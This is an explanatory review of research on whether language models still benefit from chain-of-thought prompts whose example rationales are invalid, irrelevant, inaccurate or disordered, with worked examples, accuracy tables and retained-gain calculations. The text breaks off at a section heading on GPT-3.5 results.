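# Does chain-of-thought help language models when its steps are illogical or irrelevant?

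## What a rationale is and how it can be flawed

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Written steps could matter because later runs take the model's earlier output as input. Once "32 + 42 = 74" is in the text, later runs can use the 74 without computing it again.

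A rationale, or chain of thought, is the series of steps that a person or model writes between a question and its answer. Language models often answer better with a rationale than without one. Some flawed rationales also help, and researchers disagree about why.

### From prompts to reasoning models

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. It may contain only the question, or it may start with a few solved questions, called prompt examples or demonstrations, which the model can imitate. Prompt examples do not change the model itself, and their effect ends with the conversation.

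Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added rationales to the examples in a prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt example would give only the answer, 11, but theirs first shows that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Eight such examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a widely used set of math word problems. The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without steps.

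Wei and colleagues note that, before 2022, other groups had trained models from scratch, or retrained existing ones, to write rationales. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) also cites earlier work by Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads", intermediate computations which they had tried mainly on computer programs. The new finding in 2022 was that a handful of examples in a prompt could be enough to get a model to write out its steps.

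In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that a prompt could elicit useful rationales without including examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write a rationale, and then fed that rationale back with a request for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense.

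Unlike prompting, training changes a model's parameters. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set. If that set contains rationales, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Both the rationales in the set and those the trained model later writes are called traces.

Reasoning models are models that developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long rationales before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a simple rule checked each final answer. Each attempt *i* then received a score relative to its group,

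$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where *r* is the reward. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The right attempts then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the former more probable and the latter less so. A second reward, of equal weight, covered the format, but nothing in the scheme graded the steps. A bad step inside a successful attempt therefore gains probability along with the rest. Trained this way, the model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

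DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected outputs of its earlier versions. The fine-tuning set contained about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek also produced smaller models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar outline for the company's current models, which are trained with reinforcement learning and produce a long internal chain of thought before replying.

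These long rationales differ in kind from those of 2022. In *Towards Reasoning Era*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe the older rationales as moving from one step to the next with little going back, whereas long ones can return to an earlier step and correct it. Because models can now recover from early mistakes more easily, findings on older models may not apply to newer ones.

### Three places for a flaw

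Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, write a prompt with *n* worked examples as

$$[x_1, \mathcal{T}_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, \mathcal{T}_n, y_n, x_{\text{test}}],$$

with *x* for a question, *T* for a rationale and *y* for an answer. An experimenter who wants flawed prompt examples rewrites the *T*s. The model's own rationale comes after all this, in response to the test question, and can be sound even when every *T* above it is not. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found just that: after invalid prompt examples, which still raised accuracy, the model's correct answers nearly always followed valid steps. It had copied the layout of the examples and not their logic.

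A flaw in the model's own rationale is different because the answer comes directly after it. In error propagation, a model follows a wrong step inserted into its reasoning and gives a wrong answer. Something similar happens when nobody has inserted a wrong step. *From Small to Large* (2026), which compares models on medical questions, includes one case in which two Qwen models wrote equally fluent explanations of the same length and form. The explanations differed on one anatomical fact, which decided the answer.

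Training traces are the remaining place. Here the flaw acts through many thousands of samples at once and alters how the model handles every later question. It is also rarely pure. In *Shape of Thought* (2025) the traces that end in a wrong answer are a mixture,

$$P_{\text{mix}} = \lambda P_c + (1 - \lambda) P_e,$$

where λ is the proportion of correct steps, *P_c* the distribution of correct steps and *P_e* that of erroneous ones. If λ is high, a model can learn a good deal from a trace whose last line is false.

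So a result about one of these places is weak evidence about the other two. A model that is unaffected by a bad example in its prompt may still follow an error in its own reasoning, and we can't predict from either behavior how training on 10,000 bad traces would change the model. Wang and colleagues warned early on that learning from a prompt could be very different from fine-tuning.

### Four flaws in one word problem

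Wang and colleagues used this problem, slightly shortened here: Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35. How many do they have left? The invalid and irrelevant versions of the rationale below are based on theirs.

| Rationale | Steps | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Together they have 32 + 42 = 74. After eating 35 they have 74 − 35 = 39. | None |
| Invalid | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. They eat 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 are left. | The steps do not lead to the answer, and the 6 comes from nowhere |
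| Inaccurate | Together they have 32 + 42 = 84. After eating 35 they have 84 − 35 = 49. | The method is right but a sum is false |
| Irrelevant | Patricia will cut off 19 inches of hair and wants 31 left, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 must still grow. | Neither the objects nor the numbers are those in the question |
| Incoherent | After eating 35 they have 74 − 35 = 39. Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. | The 74 appears before the step that produces it |

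A step is valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps. It is inaccurate if it is on topic but states something false. The two faults overlap, because 32 + 42 = 84 does not follow from anything either. The distinction is still useful, because the invalid version fails as an argument even though all its sums are correct, while the inaccurate version goes wrong only in one sum. Researchers use "validity" loosely. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that in mathematics it often just means correct calculation, and Yu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, count coherence as part of validity.

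A relevant step uses the objects in the question and bears on what it asks. To test irrelevant rationales, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole rationale, as in the table, and so changed the example's answer to 21, which is wrong for Leah's question. Zhou and colleagues kept the sound steps and the right answer but inserted true, useless sentences, such as a list of the Earth's five oceans in the middle of an addition in base 9. They added inaccurate steps in the same way. Two experiments on "irrelevant" rationales can therefore differ a great deal in how much sound reasoning they leave in the prompt.

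A rationale is coherent if no step depends on a later one. The incoherent version in the table only swaps two sentences. For their harshest version, Wang and colleagues shuffled the numbers and the wording separately, so that the sisters ate 74 chocolates and kept 32. Those statements are false as well as out of order, so a drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to disorder alone. Lee and Hockenmaier also call a step incoherent when it relies on a number that no earlier step explained. They add that such judgments are partly subjective, since annotators differ on which obvious steps a solution may skip.

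### Right answers after wrong steps

The invalid rationale about Leah reaches the correct answer, 39, because an experimenter designed it to, but models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning on their own. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales with right answers that Google's LaMDA 137B had written for GSM8K, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. Later counts are far higher. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), between 44% and 63% of the right answers that three small models gave on the same test came with flawed reasoning. Those models are not ten times worse than LaMDA at school arithmetic, so much of the gap probably comes from the later paper's measure, a quality score with a cut-off at 0.8.

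Harder problems raise the rate too. Lee and Hockenmaier cite 51.8% for invalid rationales with right answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes Mahdavi and colleagues' manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems. When OpenAI's o1 had the right final answer, its full solution was correct 12.5% of the time, compared with 0% for DeepSeek R1. Both are early reasoning models, well behind those of late 2026.

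Case studies in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether each step fits a given text, show two ways a model can reach a right answer despite a bad step. It may fall back on something it memorized that happens to be right, or it may correct a mistake but leave the bad step in the rationale. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) supports the memory explanation. When models gave only a final answer, with no steps, the correct one was often among their top candidates, especially on problems where the written solution had jumped to the answer without justification. A developer who keeps only traces with right answers will therefore keep some bad reasoning.

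### Measuring how much of the benefit survives

Comparing a flawed rationale with a sound one takes a third number, the answer-only baseline. This is the model's accuracy when its prompt examples, or its training data, contain answers but no steps. The retained gain is the share of the benefit of sound rationales that flawed ones keep:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{flawed} - \text{baseline}}{\text{sound} - \text{baseline}}$$

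If a model scores 20% without any steps, 50% with sound rationales and 40% with flawed ones, the ratio of flawed to sound accuracy is 40/50, or 80%. But the model gets 20 of those 40 points without any steps. Sound rationales add 30 points and flawed ones add 20, so the retained gain is 20/30, or 67%. The gap between the two measures grows as the flaw gets worse. If accuracy with flawed rationales is 20%, they add nothing, yet the ratio is still 40%. If it is 10%, they do active harm, and the retained gain is negative (−33%) while the ratio is still positive (20%).

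Wang and colleagues report that invalid prompt examples keep "over 80-90%" of normal performance, a figure that divides accuracy with invalid examples by accuracy with sound ones. Their GSM8K accuracies were 15.4% at baseline, 48.5% with sound examples and 39.5% with invalid ones, which gives a ratio of 81%. The retained gain, which subtracts the baseline from both accuracies before dividing, is 73%. Burns and colleagues used a fraction of the same form, the "performance gap recovered", in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), for strong models that learn from weaker ones. The retained gain means little when sound rationales barely improve accuracy. If they add only two points, a one-point change in accuracy with invalid rationales moves the retained gain by 50 percentage points.

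### Two expectations

One might expect rationales to help through their content, with each step supplying a result that the next one needs. A model with flawed steps should then do no better than a model with none.

The other is that the benefit comes from something a flawed rationale can share with a sound one. This might be form, if the examples only show the model that it should write out steps and it can already reason. Kojima and colleagues' results give this some support. With text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, eight examples without steps gave 15.6% and eight with steps gave 48.7%. "Let's think step by step", with no examples, gave 40.7%, about three quarters of the way from the lower score to the higher. The benefit might instead come from length, since the model runs once more for each extra token. In that case even meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, could help. Or it might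 come from recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which used questions about single facts that need no chain of inference, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly, and only 5–15% of those they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) treats recall of related facts and pure extra computation as separate hypotheses.

Wei and colleagues tested two of these rival explanations in 2022. Replacing the steps with rows of dots left accuracy near the baseline, and so did putting the rationale after the answer. They took the second result as evidence against recall. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because facts written after the answer can't help the model reach it. The test rules out only that the worked examples alone make the model recall relevant facts.

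The four flaws can distinguish these explanations. If content produces the gain, rationales with any of the four flaws should retain little of it. If form or length is enough, they should all retain most of it. If recall explains the gain, the invalid rationale about Leah should keep much of its value because it still mentions her chocolates, while the one about Patricia's hair should not.

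## Prompt examples with invalid, irrelevant or disordered steps

Wei and colleagues showed that eight worked examples could more than double a model's accuracy, but not which part of the examples caused the gain. Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues divided rationales into "bridging objects", the numbers or names that a model has to pass through to reach the answer, and "language templates", the wording around them. In Leah's problem, "32 + 42 = 74" is a bridging object and "So in total they had" is part of a template. Wang and colleagues then corrupted the numbers, the wording or both, and measured how much of the gain remained.

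### Seven altered prompts

The test questions were 800 word problems from GSM8K and the 125 questions of Bamboogle. To answer a Bamboogle question, such as one about the name of Dambar Shah's grandchild, the model has to find one fact through another. Sound rationales help a great deal on both tasks, so flawed ones could have done much worse. The prompt contained eight solved examples for GSM8K and four for Bamboogle, and the main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

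For the invalid prompt, Wang and colleagues rewrote every rationale by hand. They kept the facts restated from the question but changed all the later steps so they no longer led to the answer. One example asks how many trees some workers planted if a grove went from 15 trees to 21. The invalid rationale adds 15 and 21 to get 36, assumes there were six workers, and divides 36 by 6 to get 6, which happens to be the right answer.

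The other six prompts alter the sound examples. Three shuffle the numbers, the wording or both. The other three replace the numbers, the wording or both with material unrelated to the question.

| Prompt | Leah's rationale, abridged | Answer shown | GSM8K accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | 39 | 15.4% | 0% |
| Sound | In total 32 + 42 = 74. After eating 35, 74 − 35 = 39 left. | 39 | 48.5% | 100% |
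| Invalid | The sister has 10 more. 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 left. | 39 | 39.5% | 73% |
| Numbers disordered | Leah had 74 and her sister 32. In total 39. After eating 35, 42 left. | 39 | 35.8% | 62% |
| Wording disordered | After eating 32, 42 left. Leah had 74 and her sister 35. In total 39. | 39 | 25.8% | 31% |
| Both disordered | After eating 74, 32 left. Leah had 39 and her sister 35. In total 42. | 39 | 23.1% | 23% |
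| Numbers irrelevant | In total 19 + 31 = 50. After eating 29, 50 − 29 = 21 left. | 21 | 27.5% | 37% |
| Wording irrelevant | Patricia's hair must reach 32 + 42 = 74 inches, so 39 more must grow. | 39 | 32.8% | 53% |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia's hair must reach 19 + 31 = 50 inches, so 21 more must grow. | 21 | 11.0% | −13% |

Invalid steps reduced accuracy the least. The prompt about Patricia's hair with unrelated numbers reduced it the most, and the model did worse with that prompt than with no steps at all. Disordered wording reduced accuracy more than disordered numbers did. Irrelevant numbers were somewhat more harmful than irrelevant wording. With 800 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so gaps of two or three points between rows could be due to chance, but the larger ones are reliable.

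The results on Bamboogle were similar but less precise. They are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. Answer-only examples scored 20.6, sound ones 45.2 and invalid ones 39.4, so invalid examples kept 76% of the gain from sound ones over answer-only ones. Prompts with both components disordered kept 54% of that gain, and those with both irrelevant kept 13%.

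The paper's figure of "over 80-90%" is the score with invalid examples as a share of the score with valid ones, without subtracting the baseline. For final answers on Bamboogle, this share is 87%. The paper's highest figures come from a different measure, the proportion of necessary intermediate numbers or names that the model derived. On that measure, invalid examples reached 91% of the valid-example score on GSM8K and 98% on Bamboogle. The measure has no answer-only baseline, because a model that writes no steps shows no intermediate results. The share of the gain that invalid examples retain therefore cannot be calculated.

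Wang and colleagues concluded that there was probably no systematic difference between the sound and invalid prompts, but their GSM8K counts show one. Exactly one of the two prompts led to the right answer on 196 questions, the sound prompt on 134 and the invalid prompt on 62. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would come up less than once in a million tries. On Bamboogle the split was 14 to 6, which could easily be chance. So the invalid examples kept most, but not all, of the benefit on GSM8K.

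Wang and colleagues grouped the GSM8K questions by difficulty, measured by the number of steps each required. Bad logic in the examples lowered accuracy by about the same amount in each group.

### What the model wrote

The model's rationales and mistakes were similar after invalid and valid examples. Wang and colleagues compared 20 questions that the model got wrong only after the invalid prompt with 20 that it got wrong only after the valid one. Calculation errors made up 20% of each group. Missing steps made up 35% of the invalid-prompt group and 25% of the valid-prompt group, and misunderstandings of the question made up 45% and 55%. These differences are negligible in samples of 20.

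The model did copy other faults. When both the numbers and the wording in the examples were irrelevant, it wrote irrelevant rationales for 15 of the 20 questions that the researchers checked, often about cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which were not in the questions. The researchers suspected that these topics were common in the mathematical part of the model's training text. After examples with disordered wording, 14 of 20 rationales were also disordered. After examples with irrelevant numbers, the model's rationales used fewer than 60% of the numbers in the question, compared with around 80% under the other prompts.

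This is a strange pattern for a model that learns from examples. Wang and colleagues point out that the invalid prompt can be seen as its own task, which is to write bad arguments that end in the right answer. By that standard text-davinci-002 failed, since it kept writing good arguments. It followed the topic and order of the examples but didn't copy their most unusual feature, the invalid reasoning. A person shown eight solutions like the one with the six imaginary tree-planters would probably notice that something was wrong with all of them.

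### The final answers changed as well

The change in Leah's answer from 39 to 21 illustrates a weakness in the design, since all eight arithmetic examples with irrelevant numbers have wrong answers. One asks how many cars are in a lot after two more join the first three, and gives the answer as 27. In the invalid prompt, seven of the eight answers are right. The exception looks like a slip, since the rationale arrives at 37 golf balls when the correct answer is 33.

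The prompts with invalid and irrelevant steps therefore also differ in their answers, which are mostly right in the first and all wrong in the second. The low score for irrelevant numbers might come from the numbers, the answers, or both. The prompt with irrelevant wording avoids this problem because its final numbers are still right, as with the 39 inches Patricia's hair has left to grow. It kept 53% of the gain, clearly less than the invalid prompt. This supports the view that relevance matters more than validity, though by a smaller margin than the −13% for fully irrelevant examples would suggest.

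Some evidence suggests that the wrong answers were not the main cause. Two of the four invalid Bamboogle examples also end in a wrong answer, but the prompt still retained 76% of the gain. One example names the wrong man as the longer-lived, and the other says a fashion designer died of intoxication when he was actually shot. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Min and colleagues that random labels in examples do little harm on some classification tasks. This evidence doesn't settle the question for arithmetic, where a clean test would need irrelevant numbers followed by the correct answer.

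The disordered prompts keep the correct answers, but a rationale can contradict the answer that follows it. In the prompt with disordered numbers, one example ends its reasoning with 42 chocolates left but gives the answer as 39. This prompt still kept 62% of the gain from chain-of-thought.

### Models that knew more lost less

Wang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on three other models. Text-davinci-003 was the successor to text-davinci-002. PaLM was a large Google model without extra training to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM was a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on many tasks, including arithmetic with written rationales.

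| Retained gain on GSM8K | PaLM | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 76% | 92% | 101% |
| Numbers disordered | 84% | 90% | 105% |
| Wording disordered | 31% | 68% | 100% |
| Both disordered | 41% | 40% | 101% |
| Numbers irrelevant | 28% | 81% | 102% |
| Wording irrelevant | 25% | 93% | 103% |
| Both irrelevant | 6% | 3% | 102% |
| *Accuracy, answer only* | *15.0%* | *15.2%* | *21.8%* |
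| *Accuracy, sound* | *37.0%* | *54.5%* | *63.8%* |

Text-davinci-003 still did well when either the numbers or the wording was irrelevant, but not when both were. One relevant element was apparently enough to tie the rationale to the question and keep the model working on it. The prompt with irrelevant numbers scored 81% even though all eight of its answers were wrong, so the wrong-answer confound can't have had much effect on this model, whatever its effect on text-davinci-002.

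Flan-PaLM scored between 63.8% and 65.8% with every prompt that contained steps, and irrelevant steps helped it as much as sound ones. Its score fell to 21.8% when the examples had no steps, so it did depend on the prompt. On Bamboogle, the altered prompts lowered its score by 3 to 8 points, which is hard to tell from noise with 125 questions.

The obvious interpretation, which Wang and colleagues also give, is that examples matter less to a model that already has the skill. If so, the results reflect what the model learned in training as much as how examples work in general. Only a task the model had never practiced could show whether it can learn a new way of reasoning from a prompt, and whether bad logic in the examples would prevent this. Wang and colleagues looked at some symbolic puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words, but every step in these puzzles has the same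 wording and the order hardly matters, so most of their alterations would have changed nothing.

### Were the tasks too few and too easy?

Critics of this work objected that it relied on a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by testing invalid examples on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen from more than 200 because no reported model at the time did better on them than the average human rater. The tasks range from evaluating Boolean expressions to understanding dates, and each has roughly 200 to 250 questions.

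The prompts contained three examples per task. The researchers made the examples invalid by inserting nonsense into the reasoning, but kept the correct answers. In a Boolean example, where the task is to simplify "not not True", the invalid reasoning drops one "not" on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives. In a date example, the reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. The researchers wrote each example once and did not adjust it to get better results.

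The test used Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code. Averaged over all 23 tasks, examples with valid reasoning did best, invalid ones came close behind, and answer-only examples came last. The ranking varied considerably by task, and no prompt type did best on every task. These results answer the complaint about the number of tasks and partly answer the one about difficulty, at least by the standards of 2023.

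However, Codex benefited from rationales mostly on the algorithmic tasks. On tasks about ordinary language, the gains were mediocre and sometimes negative. Where sound steps don't help, invalid ones should do about as well, so including these tasks brings the two averages closer together. The algorithmic tasks are therefore the better test, but their invalid rationales were not invalid throughout. The Boolean example opens with a correct statement of the order of operations, which would help anyone solve the next question.

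While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed errors in three of the published "sound" ones. Suzgun and colleagues, who had written these prompts for the original BIG-Bench Hard experiments, confirmed the errors. In the worst one, a rationale that should multiply −41 by −3 changes −41 to −61 without explanation, then gives the product as 123, which is right for the original numbers but wrong for the new ones. Another prompt put a walker at the wrong coordinates, and the third misspelled a name. These errors are far less serious than the deliberate nonsense, but they mean that some of the accuracy researchers had credited to sound examples came from slightly flawed ones.

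Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, and they chose Codex because it had gained the most from rationales in the earlier experiments. A model that benefits more from steps of any kind might also be less affected by their quality. The Flan-PaLM results are consistent with this, but two models are not enough to establish it.

### Strange symbols and wrong sums

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) asked a similar question in *Text and Patterns*, a few months before Wang and colleagues. They divided examples into symbols (the numbers, dates or names), patterns (such as equations, or a fixed form of argument) and the remaining text. Their main model was a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The tasks were GSM8K, date questions, sorting digits, and judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.

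| Accuracy | GSM8K | Dates | Sorting | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 10.1% | 31.6% | 46.0% | 71.1% |
| Sound | 27.4% | 45.2% | 60.6% | 93.7% |
| Abstract symbols | 25.7% | 37.4% | 61.8% | 92.1% |
| Unusual symbols | 28.2% | 44.5% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4% | 44.8% | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| *Retained gain, wrong patterns* | *83%* | *97%* | *129%* | *−111%* |

In the version with abstract symbols, Greek letters stand in for numbers: Shawn starts with α toys and gets β more from each parent. In the version with unusual symbols, he has 5.5 toys, or the date is in the year 3069. Neither change hurt arithmetic performance much. Wang and colleagues warn against counting this as more evidence that flawed steps work. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed the questions to match, so a rationale about 5.5 toys follows a question about 5.5 toys and is sound. The result does show that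 the prompt examples didn't need to contain the particular numbers in the test questions.

The wrong patterns contain real errors, such as false sums (5 + 3 = 7) and dates that are off by a couple of days. Performance hardly dropped on three of the four tasks, and even improved slightly on sorting.

Sports was the exception. The sound rationale names the athlete's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and calls the sentence plausible if the two match. When the examples gave a false sport, accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly below chance for a yes-or-no question. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suspect that the model was actively producing wrong answers. Sports may differ from word problems because a false sport destroys the only rule the examples teach, while the method of a word problem remains visible even when a sum is false.

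They also tried mismatched wording on GSM8K, and their result agrees with Wang and colleagues. When the question was about Shawn's toys and the rationale was about Teddy's cookies, with the same numbers, accuracy fell to 16.6%, which kept 38% of the gain. The model sometimes made the same kind of substitution, writing about sweaters when the question was about apples. For this model, a trivial change of topic did more harm than false arithmetic. Leaving only the equations eliminated the gain (10.0% accuracy), while leaving only the words kept about two thirds of it (21.5% accuracy).

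*Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Ye, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes the computation in a rationale from the language that expresses it. According to Wang and colleagues, some examples in these experiments had wrong calculations and others lacked some of the numbers or wording. Wang and colleagues' own invalid arithmetic examples contain no wrong calculations. In one, 10 + 35 = 45 is correct but isn't needed to solve the problem. A result for wrong calculations therefore need not hold for invalid steps with correct calculations, or the reverse.

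On GSM8K, PaLM kept 83% of its gain from chain-of-thought prompting when the examples contained Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's false sums, and 76% when they contained the invalid steps used by Wang's team. With sound examples, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh measured an accuracy of 27.4% and Wang's team measured 37.0%, so they probably used different versions of PaLM, and the difference between 83% and 76% means little.

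### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the models in these experiments are obsolete. Text-davinci-002 got more than half of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K wrong when prompted with sound examples, whereas even small models from the following years solve most of them. Several groups have since run related experiments on newer models, but none used Wang's seven prompts.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a repetition in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested the effects of false steps and false answers separately, using Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One set of prompts had false rationales with correct answers, and the other had correct rationales with false answers. To make the rationales false, they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division for GSM8K, and shifted the dates in the steps by 30 days for date questions.

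With four or five examples, neither false rationales nor false answers made much difference, as in the older work. With 40 examples, false rationales cut accuracy roughly in half on both GSM8K and the date questions, even though every answer in the prompt was correct. False answers after correct rationales did comparable damage. Schaeffer and colleagues asked in 2023 whether more bad examples would make models more sensitive to them, and on these tasks they clearly do. Wang used at most eight examples and Schaeffer three, so the familiar claim that invalid examples are nearly harmless may hold only for short prompts.

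The results were different on a third task, Coin Flip, in which the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not turned it over. False rationales barely affected performance, even in large numbers, but false answers did more harm than on any other task because the model learned to reverse its answers. A consistent reversal is easy to learn when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". Yang and colleagues saw this in a model with 8 billion parameters, although earlier researchers had thought that only far larger models could learn such a reversal from a prompt.

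Yang and colleagues also gave three models examples from an entirely different task, such as sports questions before a GSM8K problem. The models still did arithmetic, and some came close to the accuracy they had with proper examples. This differs from Wang's result for irrelevant rationales, possibly because the sports rationales answered the questions they followed, while Wang's rationale about Patricia's hair followed a question about chocolates. An example that teaches a model to write about something else is misleading, and could well do more harm, even to a good model, than an off-topic example that teaches it to answer in steps.

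Stronger models may gain little even from intact examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) shuffled all the words in the examples, replaced half the words with "XXX", or replaced every word. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters mostly did about as well with these damaged examples as with intact ones, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. But they did equally well with no examples, as long as the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

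Wang's baseline used answer-only examples, which discouraged the model from writing steps, while Cheng's used an instruction that asked for them. Wang's comparison therefore tests whether steps help, while Cheng's tests whether example steps help a model that already writes its own. The newer Qwen models gained almost nothing from the examples, so the denominator of the retained gain is close to zero and the fraction isn't meaningful. Older and weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still benefited from examples.

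Part of the apparent benefit of examples on recent models was a scoring artifact. Common test software took the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models tended to put their answer in a marked box and sometimes wrote other numbers after it. With examples, they used a format the software could read. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, prompts without examples scored higher. The artifact doesn't undermine Wang's main comparison, because his answer-only prompts also contained examples that showed the model how to present an answer.

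One of Cheng's checks does weaken another of Wang's arguments. Wang and colleagues had argued that validity matters little because so many questions, 62, came out right only with the invalid prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with eight sound examples and with none. Its accuracy was almost identical, but it got 91 questions wrong only with the examples and 92 wrong only without them. Almost any change to a prompt makes some answers right and others wrong, so the 62 questions are not evidence about whether validity matters.

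Reasoning models can do worse when given examples, even excellent ones. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025; a different team from Wang's of 2022) gave Qwen3 models and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 long solutions that R1 had written for closely related problems. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered it by 4–8%. Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests, even though the distilled models had been trained on R1's solutions, which have the same style.

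The errors often came from copying. One example dealt with two four-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8, and split the digits into groups that each add up to about 18. The test question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the sums of 18 and did not apply the conditions for divisibility. Accuracy improved when the researchers removed the example after the model had finished reasoning and before it wrote its final answer, but remained lower than without examples. Text-davinci-002 had copied the topic and order of its examples but not their logic. These much stronger models also copied surface features, this time from a sound argument that didn't fit the question.

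Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested the newest models of this group, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, alongside several older ones. They altered the questions in the examples but left the rationales sound. One question about adding seven marbles to four, for instance, was given an irrelevant weight in kilograms. The examples' answers remained correct, yet accuracy often fell, mostly in smaller models, on harder tasks and when a larger share of the examples had changed. This makes every experiment with flawed steps harder to interpret. If an unusual question can make a correct example harmful, then a drop in accuracy after a rationale is altered may come from the oddness of the text as well as from its faulty logic. An experimenter needs an equally odd but sound rationale to tell the two effects apart.

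## False or off-topic sentences added to sound prompt examples

Wang and colleagues replaced whole rationales. In real use, a bad example is more likely to be a sound argument with an unnecessary explanation or a wrong calculation added. Zhou and colleagues built a test set for this case called NoRa, short for "noisy rationales". On some of its tasks, the added sentences removed nearly all the benefit of the examples, whereas Wang's invalid examples kept about three quarters of the benefit on school arithmetic.

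### How the noise gets in

NoRa contains 26,391 questions of five kinds. Two kinds are sums, one in base 9 and one in base 11. In two more, the model translates commands such as "walk right twice" into action codes, and in one of these the test questions require longer sequences than any example shows. The fifth is about family relations, such as what to call a sister's husband's daughter.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write sentences to insert between the steps of sound rationales, and left everything else unchanged. To a rationale of *k* steps they added

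$$\lfloor \varepsilon k + \tfrac{1}{2} \rfloor$$

sentences, where the noise ratio ε was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. A base-9 rationale has eight steps, so it received two, four or six insertions. One example adds 64 and 62 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the right answer is 136.

| Version | Rationale, abridged (insertions in italics) |
|---|---|
| Sound | 4 + 2 = 6 in base 10, so write 6 and carry 0. 6 + 6 = 12 in base 10, which is 9 + 3, so write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 136. |
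| Irrelevant | 4 + 2 = 6 in base 10. *There are six types of quarks.* That fits in one digit. *An octave has eight notes.* So write 6 and carry 0 … The answer is 136. |
| Inaccurate | *9 + 8 = 17.* 4 + 2 = 6 in base 10. That fits in one digit. *8 + 3 = 11.* So write 6 and carry 0 … The answer is 136. |

The "inaccurate" sums, such as 8 + 3 = 11, are true in base 10 and false only when read in base 9, where 8 + 3 = 12. The sound steps also add in base 10 before converting, but they label those sums as base 10, and the insertions don't. The insertions are therefore off-topic as much as false, and we can't tell from the base-9 results which of the two does the harm. The insertions about families, such as "uncle's niece is nephew", are plainly false.

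### Results for GPT-3.5

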